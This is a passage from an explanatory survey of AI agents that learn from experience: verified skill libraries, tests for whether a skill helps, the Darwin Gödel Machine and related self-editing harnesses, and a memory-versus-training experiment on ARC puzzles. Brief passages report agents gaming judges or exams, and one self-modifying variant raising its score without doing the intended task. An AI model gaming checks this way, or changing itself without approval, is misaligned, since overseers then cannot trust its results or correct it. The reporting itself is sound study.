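The service records each attempt's actions, tool results and outcome, and who verified it. Only successes confirmed by a tool, an authorised person or an outside system can support a new skill. One model, the Reflector, proposes a skill and cites the recorded events behind each claim. Ordinary code checks that those events exist, and a scanner looks for personal data and planted instructions. A second model, the Curator, decides whether the events support the claims and compares the proposal with existing skills.

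By default, the service then admits the skill without a person's approval, although a company can require it. Zep doesn't run the skill before admitting it, since that would require a sandbox and access to each customer's tools. Customers can run their own tests and make admission depend on the results.

A skill based on one success starts as provisional. The service ranks search results by how well they match the request, multiplied by a weight:

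w = (k · n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

Here n is the number of separate successes the skill is based on, counting an attempt and its retries as one. Agents have since used the skill in t verified attempts and succeeded in s of them. The constant k sets how much weight the original evidence gets relative to later attempts. With k = 4, a skill based on one success starts at 0.5, and two failures lower it to 2/6, or 0.33.

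Whether a skill counts as established depends on a stricter measure, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. This lower bound is only 21% after one success in one use and 72% after ten successes in ten uses.

Chalef and colleagues tested the service by having a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt each task, then compiling skills from its successful attempts. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The table gives the results for one of them, Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium reasoning effort.

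| Benchmark | No skills | Skills | Claude Opus 5.5, no skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service at a simulated bank | 21.1% | 36.6% | 57.2% |
| AppWorld | 91.6% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Office operations under company policies | 35.7% | 45.9% | 52.8% |

The skills raised success in all 26 combinations of model, effort and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. Most of this gain came on repeats of tasks that Opus had already solved. In the bank tasks, success rose by 17.0 points on those Opus had solved in all four attempts and by 0.6 points on those it had never solved.

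On AppWorld, little of the improvement carried over even to closely related tasks. AppWorld has three versions of each scenario, with different details. Scores rose by 5.9 to 22.2 points on tasks whose own successful record had contributed to a skill. On other versions of the same scenarios, scores changed by −1.4 to +2.1 points, except in one model setting, where they rose by 9.0. Scores were already high, which left little room for improvement, but the skills may also have been too specific.

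Skills did transfer between the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. Zep compiled 22 skills from attempts by Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the same model then used them in rooms it had not seen. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when every prompt contained the same worked example. The gain was much smaller, from 74.6% to 82.8%, when the example matched the type of task and so already showed the model what to do.

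### A procedure that works by accident

Suppose a user asks for a playlist of songs they have both liked and downloaded. The agent misreads the request and writes a program that collects every song on either list. By chance, this user has downloaded exactly the songs they liked:

| User | Liked | Downloaded | Correct playlist | Program's playlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
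| Second | A, B, C | B, C, D | B, C | A, B, C, D |

The first playlist is correct, so even a perfect judge of the outcome accepts it, and the agent saves the program as a skill. The mistake appears only with the second user. Zep's rule that someone other than the agent must verify each success doesn't help, because verifying the first playlist doesn't verify the method that produced it. After the second user complains, the skill's weight falls, but agents can still find it if nothing matches better.

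Chalef and colleagues found a similar failure in AppWorld. One version of a scenario asked for songs the user had both liked and downloaded, and another for songs the user had liked or downloaded. The service kept only one of these two rules, and agents in two model settings did worse on that scenario with skills than without.

More test cases make a faulty program less likely to pass by chance. If the two lists match for 30% of users, the faulty program has a 30% chance of passing one random test but only a 2.7% chance of passing three (0.3³). However, a useful procedure that works 90% of the time would pass all three only 73% of the time, so requiring skills to pass every test would exclude some useful ones.

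### Checking a skill before keeping it

*SoK* argues that the main obstacle to libraries like these is now verifying skills before adding them, rather than writing them. The playlist program shows what different checks can miss.

| Check | What it can establish | Would it catch the playlist error? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the skill | It finishes without an error | No |
| Tests with known answers | It gives the right result on those cases | Only if a song is on just one of the lists |
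| Another model | The instructions look sound and fit the record | Perhaps, if the model compares them with the request |
| A person | It does what the user meant | Probably, if the person reads it closely |

Running a skill is the most basic check, and some systems go further. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes a way to build skills from scientific resources and tests them on artificial data when real data is unavailable or expensive. This can show that a skill accepts the right inputs and gives stable results, but the playlist program would still pass because it gives the same wrong playlist every time.

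*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) packages tests with skills that contain code, and a failed test can trigger a rewrite. If the same model writes the skill and its tests, they can contain the same misreading. For example, an agent that thinks "both" means "either" would write a test that expects the wrong result, so the faulty code would pass.

A judging model can also examine written advice that no program can test, but it may approve a wrong method that is clearly explained. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), agents can also learn to satisfy the judge's criteria without improving the skill. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes another option, which is to translate a skill into logical rules and check them against safety conditions. This check could show that the program never deletes a song, but not that it chooses the right songs.

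People can ask what the user meant, and *SoK* considers skills curated by people more dependable. But people can't keep up when many agents are producing skills, and they may approve skills they can't judge, as on ClawHub.

Some systems therefore admit a skill on trial and monitor the results. Li describes one that reverses a change if success on recent tasks falls by more than 20%. How often an agent uses its skills doesn't reliably show whether they help. In a benchmark Li cites, Kimi K2.5 used skills about 67% of the time but gained only 0.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.3 Codex did 6 points worse with its skills than without them.

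### An exam with fresh cases

Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, propose a more rigorous check. A program generates new versions of a task after the skill's author submits it, so the skill can't contain the answers. The agent attempts each version with and without the skill, and a score records the evidence that the skill helps.

In a simple form of the method, the score starts at 1. If the agent succeeds only with the skill, the examiner multiplies the score by 1.25, and if it succeeds only without the skill, by 0.75. If both attempts succeed or both fail, the score stays the same. The skill passes if the score reaches 20, which takes 14 wins in a row (1.25¹⁴ ≈ 22.7). A useless skill has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20, however often the examiner checks the score. In simulations, an ordinary significance test repeated after every case let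 through 20% to 34.5% of useless skills. Chettupalli and Dingari recommend a version that adjusts the multipliers and can admit a skill after seven straight wins.

Even so, most evaluations are too small for this. SkillsBench provides 18 comparisons per skill, but Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that a typical helpful skill from it would need 56 cases, or 135 if a registry also limits the share of useless skills across its library.

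Repeated submissions are particularly dangerous when an agent can keep rewriting a skill until it passes. In simulations, a useless skill had a 42.4% chance of passing at least once in 20 exams. Making the exam stricter after each attempt reduced the chance to 2.4%.

Chettupalli and Dingari also tried the exam with real models. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the exam took 28 and 52 cases to confirm two skills they had written to be helpful. A third text, meant as a useless control, also passed. It contained general advice about news writing but none of the style rules that the exam tested. Haiku still succeeded in nine of 44 cases with it and one without it. The advice may have prompted the model to apply rules it had already learned.

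In another exam, they gave the model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL a skill with deliberately wrong mathematical shortcuts. The skill raised the model's success rate by 5.7 points, which wasn't enough for the skill to pass after 600 cases. Without the skill, the model ran out of tokens in 35% of its answers because its calculations were so long, and the shortcuts reduced this to 1%. An exam like this can show that a skill helps a particular model, but someone still has to read the skill to check whether its instructions are correct.

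The exam also requires a program that can produce many versions of a task and grade the answers. Chettupalli and Dingari could generate hundreds of server logs with known answers for less than ten dollars per study. A company would find it much harder to produce 56 realistic contract negotiations and decide in advance how each should end.

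## Agents that rewrite their own program: the Darwin Gödel Machine

The agent in *Memento-Skills* rewrites its skills but not the human-written program that picks, tests and repairs them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding agent edits its own program, including the tools it uses for editing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the ACE team, introduced it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name combines Charles Darwin's with that of the Gödel machine, an older theoretical machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

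### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a formal description of its own hardware and code, and a utility function u, which puts a number on its expected future success. It also has a proof searcher, which goes through candidate rewrites until it can prove that:

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current program)

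The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself. If the machine kept its current program, it would continue searching, so the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore showed that the machine never makes a change that is good only in the short term, as long as its formal description is right.

The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A Gödel machine therefore has to pass over some good rewrites that it can't prove are good. Language model agents face a much greater practical obstacle, because nobody knows how to prove in advance whether a change will help. A tool for running tests, for example, might help one model and confuse another, depending on how developers trained them. The DGM replaces the proof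 with an experiment, in which the changed agent attempts a set of coding tasks. Such experiments are feasible, but a change can do well in them by luck.

### One round of the loop

The DGM keeps an archive of agents. The archive starts with one simple agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, a shell and an editor that can only replace whole files. Each round adds at most one new agent.

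The system first picks a parent from the archive. If an agent solves a share α of its test tasks and already has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it. The rule favours agents with high scores and agents with few children, but every agent has some chance of being picked.

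Next, another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then describes one general improvement in the style of a bug report. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code. The parent stays in the archive, and the copy becomes its child. In this version, o1 decides what the agent changes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), programmers have traditionally used "self-modifying code" to mean code that changes while it is running, which this agent's code doesn't do. A later system, Live-SWE-agent, does change its tools during a task, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes.

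Finally, the child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates on SWE-bench attempt 200 in total. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, only 51% of the children qualified, so about half of the self-modifications broke the agent.

One successful change gave the editor a command that replaces one passage with another and fails if the passage to be replaced appears more than once. Anthropic's memory tool has the same safeguard. Other changes let the agent view selected lines of a file, have a model choose the best of several attempts at a task, and take its earlier attempts into account.

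### What the self-modification added

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent solved 38.0% of 50 tasks, up from 14.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three weaker versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
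| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the newest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, the system made almost no progress, because a bad edit passed to every later agent. Always choosing the best agent also did worse than the full method, because two of the final SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

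Agents editing their own code accounts for a smaller part of the gain. When the original agent made all the edits, so improvements to the agents did not improve the editing, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Letting each agent edit itself added another 11 points. On Polyglot, it added ten points, or five tasks out of 50. A two-week run of the full system on SWE-bench also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the versions with a fixed editor or no archive, so some of its lead may come from extra computing.

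The highest of many scores on a small set of tasks is also likely to be partly luck. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, down from 38.0% on the smaller set, while the first agent scored 14.2%. More than half of the gain remained, but Zhang and colleagues give no similar check for the whole of SWE-bench. Their best evidence against overfitting comes from testing each agent on the benchmark it wasn't developed on. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only slightly better than the first agent's 20.0%.

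### Whether the changes help other models

A harness improvement is more valuable if it still works after a developer replaces the model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improvements carried over by running the first and best agents on models that the search hadn't used.

| Benchmark | Model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
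| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench changes clearly helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained even more than the model used in the search, probably because the original editor, which had to replace whole files, had limited its performance.

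Gains of about one point don't support Zhang and colleagues' view that the Polyglot results are also evidence of generality. Most of the Polyglot improvement seems to have come from fixing problems specific to o3-mini. Giving the first agent Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a higher score (32.0%) than 80 rounds of self-modification with o3-mini (30.7%).

### What people controlled

The agents could edit only their own code. People chose the benchmark tasks, the scoring, the rule for selecting parents and the model, whose weights stayed frozen. Each agent ran in a sandbox with time limits. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account from one of the organisations behind the project, adds that people supervised the runs and strictly limited web access. The archive also recorded every change, so researchers could trace the origins of an agent's behaviour.

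However, nobody approved individual changes. A child that passed the tests entered the archive automatically and could start editing itself. In a side experiment with a different goal, one variant raised its score without doing the intended task.

### Later agents that revise their harness

The DGM's selection rule assumes that an agent that is good at coding will also be good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between the two abilities. Their system scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), they proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate it from the descendants it has tested so far.

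Work in 2026 moved beyond coding benchmarks and gave agents more control over what to change. *Self-Harness*, the most cautious example, lets the agent edit only code that runs at set points, such as before the agent finishes. Each edit must improve results on one set of tasks without lowering them on another. The method raised scores on tasks not used in the search for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, with relative gains of up to 132%, though each started from a minimal harness.

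*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* gives the agent much more freedom. The model solves 60 tasks from five benchmarks, then uses the same harness to read the complete records and edit the harness itself. It may change anything except the interface that calls the model, executes commands and records the run. The number of new lines is limited because, in early trials without a limit, the harness accumulated patterns that applied only to particular tasks. The limit falls from 500 to 100 over five rounds. A new version has to run and stay within the limit, but it doesn't have to score higher than the old one.

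Starting from 49 lines of code, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about five points on tasks they hadn't seen. That put their harnesses roughly level with Claude Code and Codex, which teams of engineers built. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness also scored about 12.5 points higher on five new benchmarks, but most of that gain came from one benchmark. Of the weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash gained about two points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting score. A test like the one in *Self-Harness* might have rejected some of Luna's harmful edits, but it could also have blocked changes that help only later, like those that led to the DGM's best agent.

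*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also led the DGM project, replaces o1's fixed diagnosis with a "meta agent" that decides what to change. The meta agent and the agent that solves the tasks form one program, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself. This matters outside coding, where an agent can be good at its task, such as reviewing papers, without being good at editing code.

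| System | What the agent may edit | How the system judges changes |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code, following o1's suggestions | Keeps agents that can still edit code; scores affect which become parents |
| Self-Harness | Code that runs at set points in a task | Requires better results on one set of tasks and no loss on another |
| Multi-task harness | Everything except the interface to the model and computer | Checks that it runs and stays within the limit on new lines |
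| DGM-Hyperagents | Its own code, including the part that decides what to change | Keeps agents that run; scores affect which become parents |

In one experiment, the new system had to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Its accuracy on test papers rose from 0% to 71%, but the first agent scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A better comparison is the 59% reached by a version of the DGM that people had adapted to the task by hand. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant, but the new one needed no manual adaptation.

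Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a meta agent gets better at improving agents in general. They took meta agents from runs on paper review and robotics and had them improve an agent that grades Olympiad math solutions. They kept the meta agents fixed to isolate what these had already learned. After 50 rounds, the best graders reached a median accuracy of 63%, compared with 0% using the original meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent worked almost as well (62%) as transferring the whole program, so the benefit came from how the meta agent made changes rather than from what the old agent knew about its tasks.

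This is the best evidence in these studies that an agent can learn to improve itself more effectively, but the advantage was mainly speed. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. They write that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The model, tasks, scoring and number of rounds also stayed fixed, as did the selection rule in the main experiments.

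### Written rules and executed code

More freedom to edit can also make a harness wasteful or too specialised. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which unrestricted editing gave the best score on the tasks used for development but almost no gain on new benchmarks. It also more than doubled the tokens used per task. In another study, changing every part of the harness at once left it worse than the original, because one edit could remove information that another relied on.

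Shah and Kathrotia compared ways of changing an agent's harness on 40 bug-fixing tasks that the search hadn't used. A stronger model made the edits, so the agent didn't revise itself. With the original harness, the agent, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved two tasks. Freely rewriting the whole harness raised this to 17 but used nearly four times as many tokens as the original. Editing one part at a time, and keeping only edits that passed a separate test, raised it to 16 with less than half the original's tokens. This method had more chances to find good edits, because it had 100 trial runs to learn from and free rewriting had 24.

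A third method was to write rules for the agent to read instead of changing the code. With those rules, the agent solved only one task. The first rule was not to finish with an empty or untested change, but on one of the two projects the agent did so in six of 20 tasks, up from three without the rules. It never did so when the harness contained code to block it. These numbers are small, but they support Anthropic's advice to use code for anything that has to happen every time.

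### Is a saved note already self-modification?

Under the definition used so far, a note that Claude Code saves without anyone's approval counts as autonomous self-modification, just as the DGM's edits do. This may seem odd, because the note doesn't change the model's weights and anyone can read or delete it.

One argument for counting a note as a change to the agent is that, under the formula in *Memento-Skills*, changing the memory store can change what the agent does. Du likewise writes that memory turns a stateless model into a "self-evolving" agent. There is also little difference between notes and skills. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) uses a single file format for both, and instead distinguishes adding to a history from rewriting the agent's current state.

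Like an agent that writes notes, the DGM leaves the weights alone and makes its changes in files that people can read. Its archive also preserves the earlier versions. If these features meant that writing a note wasn't self-modification, the DGM wouldn't count either. The difference between text and code is more promising, but it doesn't distinguish the DGM from all memory and skills, because skills can contain scripts and Voyager's entire library consists of programs.

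If every lasting change to the context counts as self-modification, an agent modifies itself when it saves a user's birthday. That definition may be correct, but it groups a harmless fact with a new editing procedure. It is more informative to ask who proposes, tests and approves each change, and whether the change affects how the agent makes later ones.

| Change | Who proposes it | What tests it | Who approves it | Does it affect how later changes are made? |
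|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's line in an instruction file | A person | Usually nothing | A person | Rarely |
| A note Claude Code saves unprompted | The agent | Nothing | Nobody | Only if it concerns note-taking |
| Notes rewritten by dreaming | Other agents | A comparison with past sessions | A person or a script | Only if they concern note-taking |
| A skill Memento-Skills revises | A model | A test case written by a model | A fixed rule | No, the updating procedure is fixed |
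| An edit in the DGM | o1 | Coding tasks | A fixed rule | Yes, the new agent makes later edits |
| An edit in DGM-Hyperagents | The agent | Tasks in each field | A fixed rule | Yes, and the new agent also decides what to edit |

Only the changes in the first row, and those from dreaming when a person reviews the result, go through approval. More surprisingly, an agent that rewrites its own program gets more testing than a note that Claude Code saves. The DGM tries every new agent on at least ten tasks, while nothing tests the note.

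The table leaves out whether someone can undo a change because the cases hardly differ on this. In each one, a person can restore an earlier file if the system or the user has kept a copy. The agent's actions in the meantime are harder to reverse, and in this respect the DGM was safer than an ordinary coding assistant. Its agents worked on benchmark tasks in a sandbox, and Zhang and colleagues never deployed them, whereas a bad note in Claude Code can affect a real project.

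The most important difference is in the last column, and it doesn't separate notes from code. When Claude Fable 5 played Pokémon, its `global.md` file included its own rules for using its memory folder, so a few sentences could change how it wrote every later note. *MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) makes this a regular process by having a model review cases in which the agent's memories were wrong or incomplete, then revise the instructions for extracting and pruning memories. MetaSkill-Evolve, described in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), similarly revises the skill that governs how the agent improves its other skills.

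The meta agent in *Hyperagents* also built itself a memory, so its later edits could draw on its earlier notes. For example, it recorded that its 55th version was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many. It planned to combine that version's critical reasoning with the better balance of the 64th.

A saved note is thus self-modification if the agent puts it into effect without approval. Most notes change only what the agent knows or does, but a note about how to update memory, or which tests a new skill must pass, can affect every later change. A developer could let an agent save ordinary facts freely but require a person to approve rules like these. Keeping the rules in one of Anthropic's read-only memory stores would enforce that requirement.

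## Memory against weight training: the Continual-ARC experiment

The first section left open whether stored text can teach a model a new ability as well as further training can. Nearly all the experiments discussed since then kept the model's weights fixed, so they couldn't answer that question. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) compared the two directly in *Continual-ARC*. They gave the same series of puzzles to agents with memory and to a model that kept training, and scored both the same way.

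### Puzzles that return with new inputs

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, the first edition of a benchmark that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. One rule, for example, places the input and three rotated copies of it in the four quarters of a larger grid. The agent has to infer the rule from demonstrations, which are pairs of input and output grids. Solving the puzzles takes basic ideas such as objects and counting but no specialist knowledge, so an agent can't improve much just by recalling facts from its training.

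The main series has 25 puzzles, and each appears eight times, for 200 attempts in total. A puzzle always returns with a new input, so the agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. About four puzzles are active at any time. Half of the returns come within five attempts of the puzzle's previous appearance, but the longest gap is 141 attempts. Every puzzle has an identifier, so the agent can recognize one it has seen before.

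Each attempt is a new conversation. When it ends, the agent learns whether its final answer was correct and can save anything. After the 200 attempts, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent and give it two tests. The seen test has four new inputs for each of the 25 puzzles, and the unseen test has 100 new puzzles. Lessons could in principle carry over to the unseen puzzles, because their rules use many of the same small operations, such as moving an object or filling in cells.

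### How the scoring works

Every wrong answer costs one point and every demonstration costs one point, with at most eight of each. If the agent never solves the puzzle, it pays the full 16 points. With w wrong answers and d demonstrations:

charge = w + d if solved, 16 if not

An agent that requests two demonstrations, gives one wrong answer and then answers correctly uses 3 points, or about 19% of its budget. U is the average share of the budget used, so lower is better.

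A strong model can keep U low without learning anything. Lenton and colleagues therefore also do a reset run, wiping the agent's stored state before each attempt. Let U₀ be the budget the agent uses in that run. U* is what the agent would use with perfect memory, paying the reset run's price the first time it meets each puzzle and nothing on any return. The share learned is:

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*)

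Suppose the reset run uses 40% of the budget, an agent with perfect memory would use 10%, and the actual agent uses 31%. Then L = 9/30 = 0.3, so the agent has achieved 30% of the savings possible with perfect memory. An agent that gains nothing from its memory scores 0, and one whose notes make it worse scores below 0.

On the two tests, the score is simply the share of the reset run's spending that the agent saves:

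S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

For example, one agent running on GLM-5.3 Flash used 4.6% of its budget on the seen test with its memory intact and 17.7% with its memory wiped, which gives S = 0.74. S does not reflect how well the agent plays overall, because a reduction in budget use from 2% to 1% scores the same as one from 80% to 40%.

### Results on familiar puzzles

Lenton and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash in the prime-agent harness. They also ran GPT-6 Luna in prime-agent, hermes-agent and OpenClaw. For comparison, they built two simple systems without an agent harness. The first caches every demonstration the model buys and shows it again for free when the puzzle returns. The second, a program library, also has the model write a Python program for each rule. If the program reproduces the demonstrations, the system saves it and runs it first the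 next time.

The table gives S on the seen test. The GPT-6 Luna column is for high reasoning effort, and its ranges cover the three harnesses.

| What the system keeps | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent and harness save unprompted | −0.01 | 0.25 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| The same, with a request to save liberally | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| Cached demonstrations | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
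| One checked program per puzzle, on instruction | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Without prompting, the harnesses did worse than a cache that learns no rules. GLM was the only model whose unprompted notes helped measurably. Its first run saved 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.27, which could be due to chance. The 0.25 in the table combines that run with two more from scratch, which saved 0.29 and 0.37. Its interval, from 0.17 to 0.33, excludes zero, which makes it the better estimate, but it is still only about half of what the cache saved over three runs.

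Specific instructions helped much more than a general request to save things. Lenton and colleagues told the agents to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, save it in a folder and look there first when the puzzle came back. With that guidance, the two stronger models performed nearly as well as the program library. Anthropic's advice to let its leading models use their own judgement about notes would have worked badly here, at least with these models and harnesses.

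### Where the lessons got lost

Lenton and colleagues read the stored files to find out why unprompted memory had so little effect. In prime-agent, notes disappear when the session ends unless the agent marks them as global. The prompt included this rule, but GPT-6 Luna never marked a note as global in 600 sessions, so it had no saved notes to use when a puzzle returned.

In hermes-agent, the notes lasted and reached the model. Luna loaded at least one skill on almost every return, but the skills contained general advice on how to approach a puzzle, and having them saved no work. At low reasoning effort, the harness also wrote 41 files about particular puzzles. Luna solved 52% of the returns on which it received such a file, compared with 81% of the others. This may be because the files were about harder puzzles, since hermes-agent reviews its memory only after an attempt with many tool calls.

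OpenClaw, the personal agent described earlier, has its own scheduled dreaming. Dreaming moves a note into the file that the agent reads in every session, but only after the agent's searches have found that note with three different queries. No note ever qualified, because Luna seldom searched and most of its searches failed, as Lenton and colleagues had not configured OpenClaw's memory search. In a shorter test with the search working, dreaming still moved no notes.

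GLM did save the right lessons. By the end of the series, it had written 106 notes, including a rule in words for every puzzle. But prime-agent shows only six notes at the start of an attempt, and it picks them without information about which puzzle is coming. Of the 154 times GLM was given a puzzle it already had a note for, the six notes included one for that puzzle only 40 times.

| Returning puzzles with a saved note | Number | Budget used | Solved |
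|---|---|---|---|
| Note on the list | 40 | 10.6% | 40 |
| Note not on the list | 114 | 23.7% | 108 |

Without the note, GLM spent about as much on returns as in the reset run (24.7%). If the harness had always listed the right note and the saving had persisted, average spending on these returns would have fallen from about 20% to about 11%. GLM could also search the store itself, but did so on only 43 of the 154 returns.

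Qwen instead had trouble using the notes it found. In one experiment, GLM played the whole series and wrote the notes, and both models received the guidance. In the last 50 attempts, Qwen opened GLM's saved program 30 times. The program would have given the right answer in 27 of those cases, but Qwen solved only 17 of the puzzles. The saving on the seen test was 0.34. It rose to 0.64 when Lenton and colleagues put all 71 of GLM's saved files (about 89,000 tokens) into every prompt.

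### Results on unfamiliar puzzles

To test learning in the weights, Lenton and colleagues used a method called DAgger to train Qwen to imitate GLM. Qwen first plays a puzzle in prime-agent. GLM reads a page of playing rules that Qwen doesn't see, then writes the reply it would have given in each situation Qwen met. Training adjusts an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to Qwen, to make Qwen more likely to give GLM's replies. Qwen plays later puzzles with the updated adapter while training continues in the background.

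The table gives the share that Qwen saved on each test.

| How Qwen3.5-9B learned | Seen puzzles | Unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| GLM's notes, with guidance for both models | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| All of GLM's files in the prompt | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

On familiar puzzles, stored text did as well as training, since the difference between 0.64 and 0.57 is within the margin of error. On unfamiliar puzzles, only training produced a measurable saving, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.35. The stronger models also gained little or nothing from memory on unfamiliar puzzles. The one small exception was GLM's unprompted notes, which saved 0.08 once Lenton and colleagues had repeated the test dozens of times.

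A program for one puzzle predictably doesn't solve another, but an agent might do better by storing the smaller operations that many rules share. Lenton and colleagues therefore told GLM to keep a library of reusable functions and build each program from them. GLM wrote 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs just called a function that contained the whole solution to one puzzle. Only one function appeared in more than one program. They then gave GLM the 131 functions used to build the familiar puzzles' rules. GLM used them in fewer than one in ten attempts and saved nothing.

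GLM also had little room to improve, since it solved about 94% of the unseen puzzles even with its memory wiped. In the experiment with the ready-made functions, demonstrations made up about 70% of its spending, and an agent needs some demonstrations to learn a new rule. The finding that notes don't help with new puzzles therefore comes from one model that could barely use notes and others that had less to gain from them.

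### What the teacher and the harness contributed

Qwen was trained on replies from GLM, a stronger model, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn this much from its own experience. The fairest comparison is with the versions in which GLM also wrote the notes, and those saved nothing on unseen puzzles. Even that comparison is uneven, because the notes never contained the same information as the training data. GLM's replies gave Qwen 21,047 training examples containing 21.3 million tokens, 162 times what fits in its context window. The ability to use that much material is a real advantage of training over prompting.

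Lenton and colleagues also tried training Qwen without a teacher, using only the games it won, but progress stalled after a few early successes. A company that can use GLM as a teacher could also have GLM do the work, and the trained Qwen solved only 49% of the unseen puzzles. Training Qwen therefore makes sense mainly if it is much cheaper to run than GLM. The training cost about $1,250, not counting the computing needed to run Qwen.

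Part of Qwen's improvement came from learning to use the harness, prime-agent. Before training, Qwen could hardly operate it and often failed to write an action that the program could read. It solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in the harness and 31 in a plain loop with no harness. Any measure of learning that uses the untrained Qwen in the same harness as its baseline therefore includes this gain.

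Putting the playing rules that GLM had read into the untrained Qwen's prompt saved 0.09, so training added something that the rules alone did not. The trained Qwen also solved 47 to 52 puzzles, compared with 31 in the plain loop. On puzzles it had never seen, Qwen used about 73% of its budget in the plain loop, while the trained version used 60% in the harness. Measured against the plain loop, the saving is about 0.17 instead of 0.29, which is still substantial.

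The result may be slightly inflated, because 23 puzzles from the unseen test were also used to choose the training settings. Without those 23, the saving is 0.27. In two more training runs, Qwen served two and four users with different puzzles, and the savings were 0.40 and 0.39, so the gain doesn't depend on one lucky run.

The larger uncertainty is how far the result applies elsewhere, since most of the runs used relatively small models on the easiest of three sets of puzzles. Early results with a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles follow the same pattern. The program library saved 0.92 on the seen test, the unguided harness saved nothing measurable, and neither helped with unseen puzzles. Lenton and colleagues didn't train a model on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Lenton's employer, Unify, builds agent systems, but it didn't build any of the three harnesses that performed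 poorly here. The code and records are public.

### Whether later tasks can use earlier ones

An agent's memory can help only if later tasks have something in common with earlier ones. In *AgentCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested memory designs on series of coding, research and language tasks. They built some series so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, and left this to chance in the others. The differences between better and worse memory designs were much clearer in the controlled series. In the uncontrolled series and on separate test tasks, memory often brought only limited gains and sometimes made the agent perform worse.

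This may explain why Claude gained so much from its notes on database questions. The questions came from CL-Bench, which Asawa, Glaze and colleagues introduced in *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). What an agent learns about a database from one question can help it answer the next. A firm whose agent handles unrelated requests should expect a smaller gain from notes.

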